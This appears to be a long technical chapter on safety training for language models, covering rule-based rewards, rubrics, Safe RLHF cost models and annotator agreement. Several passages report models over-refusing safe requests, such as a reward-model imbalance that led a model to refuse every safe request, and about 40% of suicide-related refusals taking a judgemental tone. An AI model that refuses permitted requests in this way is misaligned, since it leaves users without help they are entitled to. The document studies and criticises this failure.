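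Glaese and colleagues suggest that a general rule can act as a catch-all, and they included one among their 23 rules. It works well for finding missing rules, because designers can read the conversations it flags and write a specific rule for each new harm. It works less well as part of a reward, because in a plain mean of 23 rules, a harm that only the catch-all detects affects less than a twenty-third of the rule score. People also agreed less about the general rule than about the specific rules taken together.

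Even a complete list of rules would miss harms that appear only in the overall pattern of responses. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet reinforcement learning made it more biased on a test that asks about people from different social groups. On questions that didn't give enough information for an answer, its bias score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer reinforces a stereotype. This happened mainly because the trained model gave fewer "I don't know" answers.

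### Letting an AI model apply the rules

Detailed rules help only if annotators know them. When OpenAI had annotators rank responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a mistake can mean relabelling the data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative in which people write the rules and a language model applies them.

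The method starts with two policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories, such as requests for criminal advice. For each category, the behaviour policy specifies whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy, as it should when a user asks about methods of suicide. Researchers then break good and bad behaviour down into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user's morals".

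Ranking rules say which combinations are better. If the model should refuse a request, a short apology and a plain refusal rank highest, a preachy refusal ranks lower, and a response with the forbidden content ranks lowest. A grader, which is a language model with a written prompt for each proposition, estimates the probability that the proposition is true. These probabilities then enter a weighted sum:

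total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. Sparrow's plain mean gave every rule the same weight, but Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that the total reward would reproduce the rankings. For each pair of responses, the loss was

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one).

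The loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2.0 for instructions on hurting the neighbour and 0.5 for a good refusal. With the rule weights at zero, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. To bring it to zero, the weighted sum of the rules has to favour the refusal by 2.5, so the fitting raises the weights until forbidden content outweighs helpfulness. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

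People wrote this system's policies, propositions and ranking rules. Researchers also labelled 518 responses by hand, proposition by proposition, and used them to improve the grader's prompts. Annotators provided the comparisons for the helpfulness reward, which contained no unsafe requests, but nobody compared two responses for harm to fit the weights. People had already decided what makes one response worse than another when they wrote the ranking rules. Those rules were used to order four responses of varying quality, written by a language model, for each of about 6,700 prompts.

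The grader had to be a strong model. The largest one Mu and colleagues tried matched the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest.

Deciding which rules apply to a request is also a harm judgement, and people and software differed more on this. Human labels matched the automatic system's on 85% of the training prompts it marked as ones to answer. For the other 15%, a grader could check every proposition correctly and still reward the wrong kind of response.

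### Rules against human safety labels

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model on human safety data. Annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then evaluated the finished models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
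| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules scores higher on F1, which here combines the other two columns with equal weight. A developer who cares more about avoiding unsafe content might prefer the model trained on human safety data. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, 99.8% of its responses were free of unsafe content, against 96.0% for the model trained with rules.

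The over-refusal came more from the responses annotators had to judge than from their judgements. The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The instructions had asked annotators to collect varied responses without saying how many should be mistaken refusals. The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was still enough to cause the over-refusal. To correct it, the researchers inserted refusals from a list of about 50 as examples of bad responses to safe requests. The table shows the model trained on this corrected data. A rule-based reward avoids the problem because it penalises a mistaken refusal whenever the model produces one in training.

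Mu and colleagues recommend the method for behaviour that divides into explicit, easily checked rules, and expect it to be harder to apply to something like essay quality. They also warn that it reduces human supervision and could magnify the grader's biases. OpenAI announced in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the method to align models "without extensive human data collection". In the published version, human harm labels are still used to check the grader and evaluate the trained model, but no longer to train the reward directly.

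### Rubrics as safety rewards

Later work usually calls such a list of criteria a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of criteria for judging responses to a given prompt, and notes that ambiguous wording affects training because rubrics are ordinary text. Sparrow's annotators could use common sense to interpret a vague rule, whereas an AI judge's interpretation depends on its training.

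*RUBAS* (2026) applies the idea to agents, AI systems that act through software tools. Its rubric covers the whole sequence of actions, which matters because an agent that deletes the wrong files can still end with a harmless message. The rubric has four parts: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, what it finally tells the user, and how helpful it is. Each part consists of yes-or-no criteria, many of them built from templates, such as whether the agent called a required tool.

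Some rubrics turn the judge's answers into a few fixed rewards. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model being trained also acts as the judge and checks each response for ten kinds of harm. An unsafe response gets −1.0, a safe one +1.25, and one that is both safe and friendly +2.50.

These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a model can either give a curt refusal that is certain to earn 1.25 or attempt a friendlier answer that earns 2.5 if safe and −1 if unsafe. If the attempt is safe with probability p, it earns 2.5p − (1 − p) on average. This exceeds 1.25 when p is above about 0.64, so the reward favours the attempt even if it is unsafe in up to about 36% of cases. With a penalty of −10 for unsafe responses, p would have to exceed 0.9. Choosing the numbers is therefore a judgement about harm, even if the rubric's wording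 stays the same.

### A written rubric against a trained reward model

A rubric lists what matters, but it may not give each item's weight in a particular case. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, tested whether human comparisons can supply these weights. They studied how agents should repair damage they have already done, such as posting employees' personal data in a public channel.

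They began by asking 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their choices. From 40 such explanations they drew a rubric with eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it focuses on the core problem
- how likely it is to succeed
- how quickly the agent can carry it out
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it communicates with the people affected
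- whether it respects the user's choices

A larger group of 230 annotators then scored pairs of plans on each criterion and picked the better plan, which produced 1,130 comparisons. Overall, they favoured quick, focused repairs over thorough ones. Respect for the user's choices counted for more in mental health settings, and speed counted for more when an agent was directing city traffic.

The test used 50 computer tasks. For each, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted ten plans, and a second model chose which to carry out. In one version, GPT-4.1 compared the plans with the rubric in its prompt. In another, a much smaller reward model trained on the 1,130 comparisons scored the plans. Human annotators then judged the results.

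On a chess-style rating scale, the rubric version scored 75 points above the basic agent, which makes no such selection, and the reward model version scored 120 points above it. The 45-point difference means people would prefer the reward model version's result to the rubric version's about 56% of the time. Li and colleagues report significance tests only for the comparisons with the basic agent, so the 45-point difference could be due to chance.

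Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model did better because it had learned how people weigh the criteria in different situations. That is plausible, given how much the weights varied. But the experiment did not include a version like OpenAI's, with the criteria scored separately and the weights fitted to human choices, so it cannot show whether a rubric with better weights would have matched the reward model. The human labels were also noisy, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of only 0.15 on the 130 pairs that two annotators judged. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though hurried or confused answers would also lower the figure.

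### Agreement between AI judges

AI judges that apply the same written criteria can agree much more closely. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate whether a model's answers were harmful, then had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a different developer, judge a sample of 300 requests with the same rubric. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.88.

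Li and colleagues asked people to choose between repair plans with competing merits, which is harder than deciding whether an answer is harmful under a given definition. The contrast with 0.15 therefore does not mean that AI models are better judges. The high figure shows that results need not depend on which of the two models applies the rubric, but it does not show whether the rubric is right or whether people would apply it the same way. If a rubric counted any mention of a toxic gas as harmful, two AI judges could agree perfectly that the bleach warning should be penalised.

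## Rating harmfulness apart from helpfulness

An annotator who chooses the better of two responses overall must weigh harm against helpfulness, but the label does not record the weights. Suppose two annotators judge the bleach pair, and both think the warning is 4 points more helpful and 1 point more harmful than the refusal. The first treats a point of harm as cancelling 2 points of helpfulness, so the warning is 2 points ahead. The second treats it as cancelling 6, so the warning is 2 points behind, and the two annotators give opposite labels. A developer who sees only those labels could not tell whether the annotators disagree about how dangerous the warning is or about how much harm should count.

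When annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, they don't have to decide privately how to weigh one against the other. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harm comparisons in different conversations, so no pair of responses had both. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both for the same pairs and trained a separate model on each kind.

### Three questions about each pair

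Safe RLHF uses the two-stage scheme of BeaverTails. Annotators label each response safe or unsafe, then rank two responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

The table shows labels an annotator might give to the bleach pair and to the pair in which a user wants to hurt a neighbour.

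| Pair | More helpful | Less harmful | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach: refusal or warning | Warning | Refusal | Both safe |
| Neighbour: outline or full plan | Full plan | Outline | Both unsafe |

In both pairs, the more helpful response is also more harmful. Only the safety labels show that the warning is acceptable and the outline is not.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings alone, and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

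### The cost model's loss and its zero point

For each pair, the cost model's loss is

loss = −ln sigmoid(C(H) − C(L)) − ln sigmoid(s(H) × C(H)) − ln sigmoid(s(L) × C(L)).

H is the response the annotator ranked as more harmful, L is the other one, and C is the cost. The sign s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison, which is small when H has a higher cost than L. The other two terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones.

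Suppose the cost model gives the bleach refusal a cost of −2 and the warning −1. The comparison term is −ln sigmoid(1), or 0.313. The sign terms are 0.127 for the refusal and 0.313 for the warning, so the total loss is 0.753. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.313, because it depends only on the difference between them. But the total loss rises to 3.753, because both costs are now positive while both responses are labelled safe. For the neighbour pair, positive costs give a low loss, such as 1 for the outline and 2 for the full plan.

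Dai and colleagues show that the sign terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. Imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. The probability that an annotator would judge another response more harmful than this one is

sigmoid(C(response) − 0) = sigmoid(C(response)).

An "unsafe" label therefore works like a comparison in which the response was more harmful than the borderline one, and a "safe" label like a comparison in which it was less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula needs only its cost, which is zero. Every response to every prompt is compared with that same zero, so the labels set the constant that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

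Zero can separate safe from unsafe responses only as accurately as the safety labels used to train the cost model. The cost model from the first round of training put 95.62% of test responses on the same side of zero as the annotators did, but for the models from the next two rounds the figure was only about 85%. Ji, Hong and colleagues compared the zero point of a similar cost model with people's safety grades and found that it fell between grades 3 and 4, the border between unsafe and safe on their scale.

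### Maximising reward under a limit on cost

Dai and colleagues wanted the language model to respond as helpfully as possible while keeping the cost of every response at zero or below. *Safe RLHF* replaces this limit with one on the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original problem is hard to solve with neural networks because the limit applies to every possible response.

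Training then maximises

reward − λ × cost,

where λ is the price of harm in units of helpfulness. The training software tracks the average cost of recent responses. It raises λ when the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Once the model is safe enough on average, training can therefore concentrate on helpfulness, instead of pushing harmlessness too far as Anthropic's early training had done.

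Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, to compare with the adjustable λ. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable λ in GPT-4's evaluations.

A limit on the average cost still allows some harmful responses. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0. A stricter limit leaves less room for this. The researchers used a limit of 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being judged more harmful than the borderline one.

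After three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Annotators also rated the final model well above the original for helpfulness. These gains came from the whole procedure, including new prompts written between rounds to elicit harmful responses, so they do not show how much asking separate questions contributed.

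### Evidence for separate questions

Dai and colleagues tested the separate questions more directly by having annotators relabel the first-round responses with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. These rates are not corrected for chance. In reviews of a tenth of the labels, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

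Both results fit the idea that people weigh harm against helpfulness differently. But part of the improvement comes from no longer asking a question that annotators disagree on. The two annotators in the opening example would give the same answers to the separate questions and still disagree about whether a model should give the warning.

A model trained by ordinary RLHF on the combined labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Harmlessness also improved much less when the researchers kept Safe RLHF's training but used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. Such a classifier is trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, so this result suggests that rankings within each group contain useful information.

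Ji, Hong and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whose annotators gave both separate preferences and a single overall one, for a larger comparison. They trained three small language models, Alpaca1 to Alpaca3, on each kind of label. The table shows how often a trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from.

| Model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate preferences | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate preferences |
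|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better in every row, although the difference in harmlessness for Alpaca1 is only 0.4 points. The gain could have come from the separate preferences themselves or from two other differences in training. The single-preference models were trained by standard reinforcement learning on one reward, while the others were trained with Safe RLHF's adjustable λ, and the cost model also learned from safety labels.

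The design may also have understated the benefit of asking about helpfulness and harm separately. The same annotators gave the separate and overall preferences, and answering the separate questions may have made their overall choices more consistent. A better test would use different annotators for each kind of label and the same training algorithm for both.

### Disputes over the cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. In their example, one safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge another safe response slightly more harmful. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but five safety labels, so the example gives the comparisons twice the weight of the labels. The loss is then lowest when the second response has a cost of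 about +0.1.

The example does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. There, each comparison comes with a sign term for both of its responses, so the sign terms multiply along with the comparisons. With equal weights, the best cost for the second response satisfies

sigmoid(C) = 1 − sigmoid(C + 0.9),

which gives C = −0.45, on the safe side. The objection would hold for a version of the loss that counted each safety label only once.

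In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues had human experts review 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 as safe, 86 of them correctly. It gave a positive cost to a reply that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, which the researchers attribute to its sensitivity to words such as "lock picking". The cost model was roughly 85% accurate on Safe RLHF's own test data. The researchers' test prompts included many attempts to get round safeguards, which may explain part of the gap. A mistake in how they read the cost scale could also have contributed.

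Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons, although the earlier experiment had found a classifier less effective. People who compared responses for harmlessness preferred the new model's to Safe RLHF's 59% of the time, counting ties as half. But the new model also used a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable λ, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

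The new labels are also based on a broader definition of harm, which counts a response as unsafe if it contains any information that could assist misuse, whatever the user intends. Applied literally, that definition would make the bleach warning unsafe.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the separate preferences but object that a model can appear to meet the cost limit by luck. They therefore test the finished model on prompts held back from training, and accept it only if an upper estimate of its average cost is within the limit. Suppose 400 test responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. The upper estimate at 95% confidence is

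−0.2 + 1.65 × 3 / √400 ≈ 0.05.

This is above zero, so the model fails, even though its measured average is on the safe side.

The test is stricter, but the meaning of the limit is less clear. Chittepu and colleagues removed the sign terms from the cost model's loss because they thought these terms artificially inflated and deflated the costs. Without them, the loss no longer ties a cost of zero to the annotators' idea of safe, so whoever chooses the limit needs another way to find out how harmful a response with a given cost is.

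### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

When helpfulness and harmfulness are labelled separately, the trade-off between them is made by whoever sets the limit on harmfulness, rather than by the annotator. In Safe RLHF, annotators helped to place the zero point by labelling responses safe or unsafe, but the researchers tightened the limit from 0 to −3, a choice they list with the learning rates in a table of training settings.

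The advantage is that readers can criticise a limit on harm that is printed in a table, and a developer can change it without collecting new labels, whereas nobody can inspect how annotators weighed harm against helpfulness in thousands of overall preferences. The objection is that a few researchers now make a decision that many annotators used to share, and they make it without seeing individual cases. At any moment in training, λ gives harm the same weight on every prompt, while an annotator might accept a small risk in a warning that could save someone's life and reject the same risk in a joke.

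The size of the penalty can matter a great deal. When Pandit and colleagues raised their fixed penalty to 30, every response in their test counted as safe, but many became much less helpful.

Some later methods let developers or users set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains four copies of a model to favour more helpful, less helpful, less harmful and more harmful responses. Subtracting the parameters of the "less helpful" copy from those of the "more helpful" copy gives a helpfulness vector, and subtracting those of the "more harmful" copy from those of the "less harmful" copy gives a harmlessness vector. A user can add as much of each vector as they like to the original model.

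With equal amounts of both, their version of LLaMA-3.1-8B scored higher than a Safe RLHF version for helpfulness (2.00 against 1.58) but lower for harmlessness (3.25 against 5.44). These scores come from the reward and cost models in *Safe RLHF*, with harmlessness measured as negative cost.

Liang and colleagues also combined the separate labels into one preference using a fixed rule. If both responses were safe, the more helpful one won; otherwise, the less harmful one did. Although the rule put safety first, a model trained directly on these preferences scored −0.45 for harmlessness, meaning its average cost was on the unsafe side of zero.

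*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates each response. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) put the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness in the prompt and train the model to follow them. These methods make the balance easier to adjust, but someone still has to choose it. If users choose it, a user who wants to hurt a neighbour can set a low weight for harmlessness.

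### When a refusal is itself harmful

Xie and colleagues assume that feedback on each quality is independent once the prompt and response are known. This assumption is reasonable for scores from two separate models, but people may not judge the two qualities independently. In early consultations for Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues learned that annotators might have trouble understanding "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and they wrote separate guides to explain the difference.

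Refusals are particularly difficult to rate. If a refusal leaves the user at risk of mixing the wrong chemicals, an annotator could count that danger as harm or as a lack of help. Annotators who check responses against a list of harm categories are more likely to count it as a lack of help, because a bare refusal does not fall into any of the categories.

The instructions for these datasets do not fully separate the two qualities either. In one example from the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, a user wants to hurt people with sulphuric acid. A refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice ranks as more helpful than a plain refusal, though the advice is also a safety benefit. Conversely, when Dai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to judge harmlessness, they told it that a response that already meets the safety criteria should also try to offer more helpful information, so their measure of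 harmlessness partly reflects helpfulness.

The problem is most serious when the user is the person at risk. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves. It distinguishes refusing to give dangerous help from refusing to engage with someone who needs support. A single harmlessness ranking could treat both kinds of refusal as equally harmless.

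A refusal that withholds dangerous information may still hurt the person who reads it if its tone is judgemental. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm took a negative, judgemental stance, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental one.

One remedy is to ask annotators directly about refusals. *FalseReject* (2025) asks them whether a blanket refusal could miss a chance for constructive engagement or fail to give valuable guidance. Another remedy is to train models to refuse better. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes refusals that acknowledge the user's need, explain the problem and suggest an alternative. Prompting models to refuse this way improved overall refusal quality by 28.1% over a generic baseline, which suggests that helpfulness and harm prevention need not conflict.

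OpenAI included good refusals in its definition of helpfulness when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two graders that each score a response from 0 to 1. One scores how far it complies with a written safety policy. The other scores helpfulness, which can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by giving clear reasons for a refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

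reward = helpfulness × safety.

A full plan for hurting the neighbour would score 0 for safety and receive a reward of 0, however useful the user found it. A refusal that suggested ways to settle the quarrel might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness and receive a reward of 0.6, while a bare refusal might receive only 0.2. For the bleach question, a warning that complied fully with the policy and scored 0.9 for helpfulness would receive 0.9.

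Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two models that differed only in their safety training. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the model trained with this reward was safer than the one trained either to comply or to refuse, and the two were about equally safe when the user's intent was plainly malicious. They averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so that a dangerous answer could not raise a model's score by being useful.

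Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores lets helpfulness make up for lower safety unless the safety score is 0. A borderline response that scores 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets 0.5, the same as a fully safe response that scores 0.5 for helpfulness. The safety grader's intermediate scores therefore determine how much helpfulness can make up for a minor violation.

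## Measuring agreement between annotators and the consistency of each one

Annotators in the study by Dai and colleagues agreed about safety 66.53% of the time. How good that is depends on how often people would agree by chance. It also depends on how often each person would give the same answer twice, which researchers rarely check.

### Four agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, it is usually the average over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when annotators are careless, since two people who mark every item harmless without reading it agree 100% of the time.

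Cohen's kappa corrects for chance when the same two people label the same items:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything lower.

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to groups of more than two annotators. For each item, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three of four annotators call a response harmful, three of the six pairs agree. It estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' pooled labels, so different people can label different items, as long as every item gets the same number of labels.

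Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings, so it suits projects such as Sparrow, where no annotator judged every rule. It also lets researchers choose how much each disagreement counts. On a scale from 0 to 4, a common choice is the squared difference, so ratings of 0 and 1 add 1 to the disagreement, while ratings of 0 and 4 add 16. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, uses a distance that counts it as partial agreement when two annotators highlight overlapping words.

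| Statistic | Who labels the items | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two people, or all pairs in a group | Categories, without correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people throughout | Unordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of people per item, not necessarily the same ones | Unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of people, with gaps | Categories, ordered scales, numbers or sets |

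### Why rare harms lower kappa

Suppose two annotators label two sets of 100 responses. In each set they disagree on ten, five in each direction.

| Set | Both say harmful | Both say harmless | Agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Harm is common | 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In each of two sets of 100 responses, two annotators disagree on ten, so their observed agreement is 0.90. In the first set, each annotator calls 10 responses harmful and 90 harmless. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second set, each annotator uses both labels equally often, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The ten disagreements lower kappa much more in the first set because chance agreement is higher there.

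*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme case. One annotator finds a single hateful post among 100, and the other finds none. They agree on 99% of the posts, but kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 99% when the second annotator never uses the "hateful" label.

Critics object that kappa depends on how common harm is in the sample, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. They also object that its correction for chance treats easy agreements as largely luck, even though annotators who read a cake recipe and mark it harmless are not guessing.

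One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no question as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that annotators call harmful. This estimate is low when one label dominates. It is 0.18 for the set with rare harm, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. AC1 is 0.80 for the other set, so the two statistics rank the sets in opposite orders.

A related version, AC2, handles ordered scales. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports AC2 alongside exact agreement and Krippendorff's alpha because the paper's harm ratings are skewed. Most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were between opposite ends of the scale.

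The low kappa is still useful because it reflects disagreement about which responses are harmful. When one annotator calls a response harmful, the other agrees in only 5 of 10 cases in the first set, compared with 45 of 50 in the second. The first figure is a concern for a developer who wants a model to recognise harm, but neither 90% agreement nor an AC1 of 0.88 would reveal it. The full table of counts is more informative than any single statistic.

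Comparisons between two responses largely avoid the problem. If software shuffles which response appears first, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 66.53% then gives a kappa of about 0.33.

### Agreement in Anthropic's red-teaming study

The people who tried to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour also rated their own success. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested whether others agreed with those ratings. They drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half with a model that was only prompted to behave well and half with a model trained by RLHF. Three reviewers rated each conversation from 0 to 4 for how successfully the attacker had got the assistant to "say something bad".

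Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers merged the ratings into two groups, with 3 and 4 counting as success. Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 and a 4, so some of the disagreement on the five-point scale was probably between neighbouring ratings. Krippendorff's alpha with an ordered distance would have counted neighbouring ratings as a smaller disagreement.

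Kappa on the two-group version reached 0.55 when the attacker's own rating was excluded. Attackers may have judged success against a plan only they knew, or rated themselves generously. The reviewers could also discuss examples in a shared chat channel, which may have made their standards more similar.

Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as poor to fair. Attackers called about 35% of all their attempts successful. If everyone in the sample used that label at that rate, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two people agreed on about 77% of conversations. Agreement is similar among annotators of toxic language. *Something Just Like TRuST* reports an alpha of 0.56 and lists values from 0.46 to 0.64 for three earlier datasets. These figures are only roughly comparable because harm is more common in some samples than in others.

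Some disagreement may come from annotators' lack of knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their annotators knew enough chemistry or weapons engineering to tell a working recipe from a useless one. They also asked attackers how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them.

### How agreement limits a reward model's accuracy

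Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts annotators' choices on pairs it has not seen. If annotators disagree with one another, no model can predict every choice, and the agreement rate limits how accurate a model can be.

For a given pair of responses, let m be the share of annotators who would pick the more popular one. A model that sees only the prompt and the responses does best by always predicting the popular choice, and it is right with probability m. Two independent annotators agree if both make the popular choice or both make the other one:

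a = m² + (1 − m)².

Rearranging gives (2m − 1)² = 2a − 1, so

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

In a real dataset, m varies from pair to pair. The average of 2m − 1 cannot be larger than the square root of the average of (2m − 1)², so using the overall agreement rate in the formula gives an upper limit on accuracy. The best possible model reaches this limit only if m is the same for every pair.

If annotators agree 66.53% of the time, the best possible model would predict an annotator's choice correctly on between about 67% and 79% of pairs, depending on how the disagreement is spread. The limit is about 79% if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, and about 67% if they are unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

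Dai and colleagues' cost models matched the annotators' choice of the more harmful response in 74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17% of test pairs over the three rounds. These figures are only three to five percentage points below the upper limit. If they are taken at face value, a larger model or more comparisons of the same kind would probably improve accuracy little.

That reading relies on several assumptions:

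- The two annotators judge independently. If they confer, agreement rises and the calculated limit is too high.
- The agreement rate and the test labels describe the same kind of data. The 66.53% comes from the first round, so it compares most directly with the first cost model's 74.47%.
- The test labels are as noisy as the labels used to measure agreement. If the researchers' quality reviews removed noise from the test labels alone, a model could exceed the limit.
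- The model has no clue to who made the judgement. Each prompt had three to six responses, which gave between three and 15 pairs. If pairs from one person's ranking fell into both the training and the test data, the model could learn that person's view of the prompt.

The limit applies to predicting one person's choice. Suppose 79% of annotators would make the popular choice on every pair. A model that always predicts that choice is always right about what most annotators prefer, but it would match a single annotator's label only about 79% of the time and the majority vote of three annotators about 88% of the time. An accuracy of 75% against single labels may therefore understate how well a reward model has learned the majority's view of harm. Collecting several labels for each test pair would allow researchers to measure by how much.

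### Asking the same person twice

Like the Bradley–Terry formula, this calculation does not distinguish between people who firmly disagree with each other and people who waver. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same person the same question again.

Papers seldom report how well annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that did. Over half of these were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language. Many repeated the items within the same session, so annotators may have remembered their first answers.

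In the researchers' own test, sixteen people labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. When the task was to mark social media posts as offensive or not, two different people agreed 68.3% of the time, and a person agreed with their own earlier answer only 74.4% of the time. Annotators therefore disagreed with themselves about four-fifths as often as they disagreed with each other.

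The researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary posts. The figures are also rough because there were only 16 annotators. Still, they show that much of the apparent disagreement between people can come from each person's own inconsistency. That inconsistency limits how often even a model built for one annotator could match that person's answers. If the annotator's two answers are independent, the formula above puts the limit at about 85% for a self-agreement rate of 74.4%.

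*Consistency is Key* proposes combining the two measures to diagnose the cause of disagreement:

| | People agree with one another | People disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person is consistent** | The item is straightforward | The item is subjective, and people hold different views |
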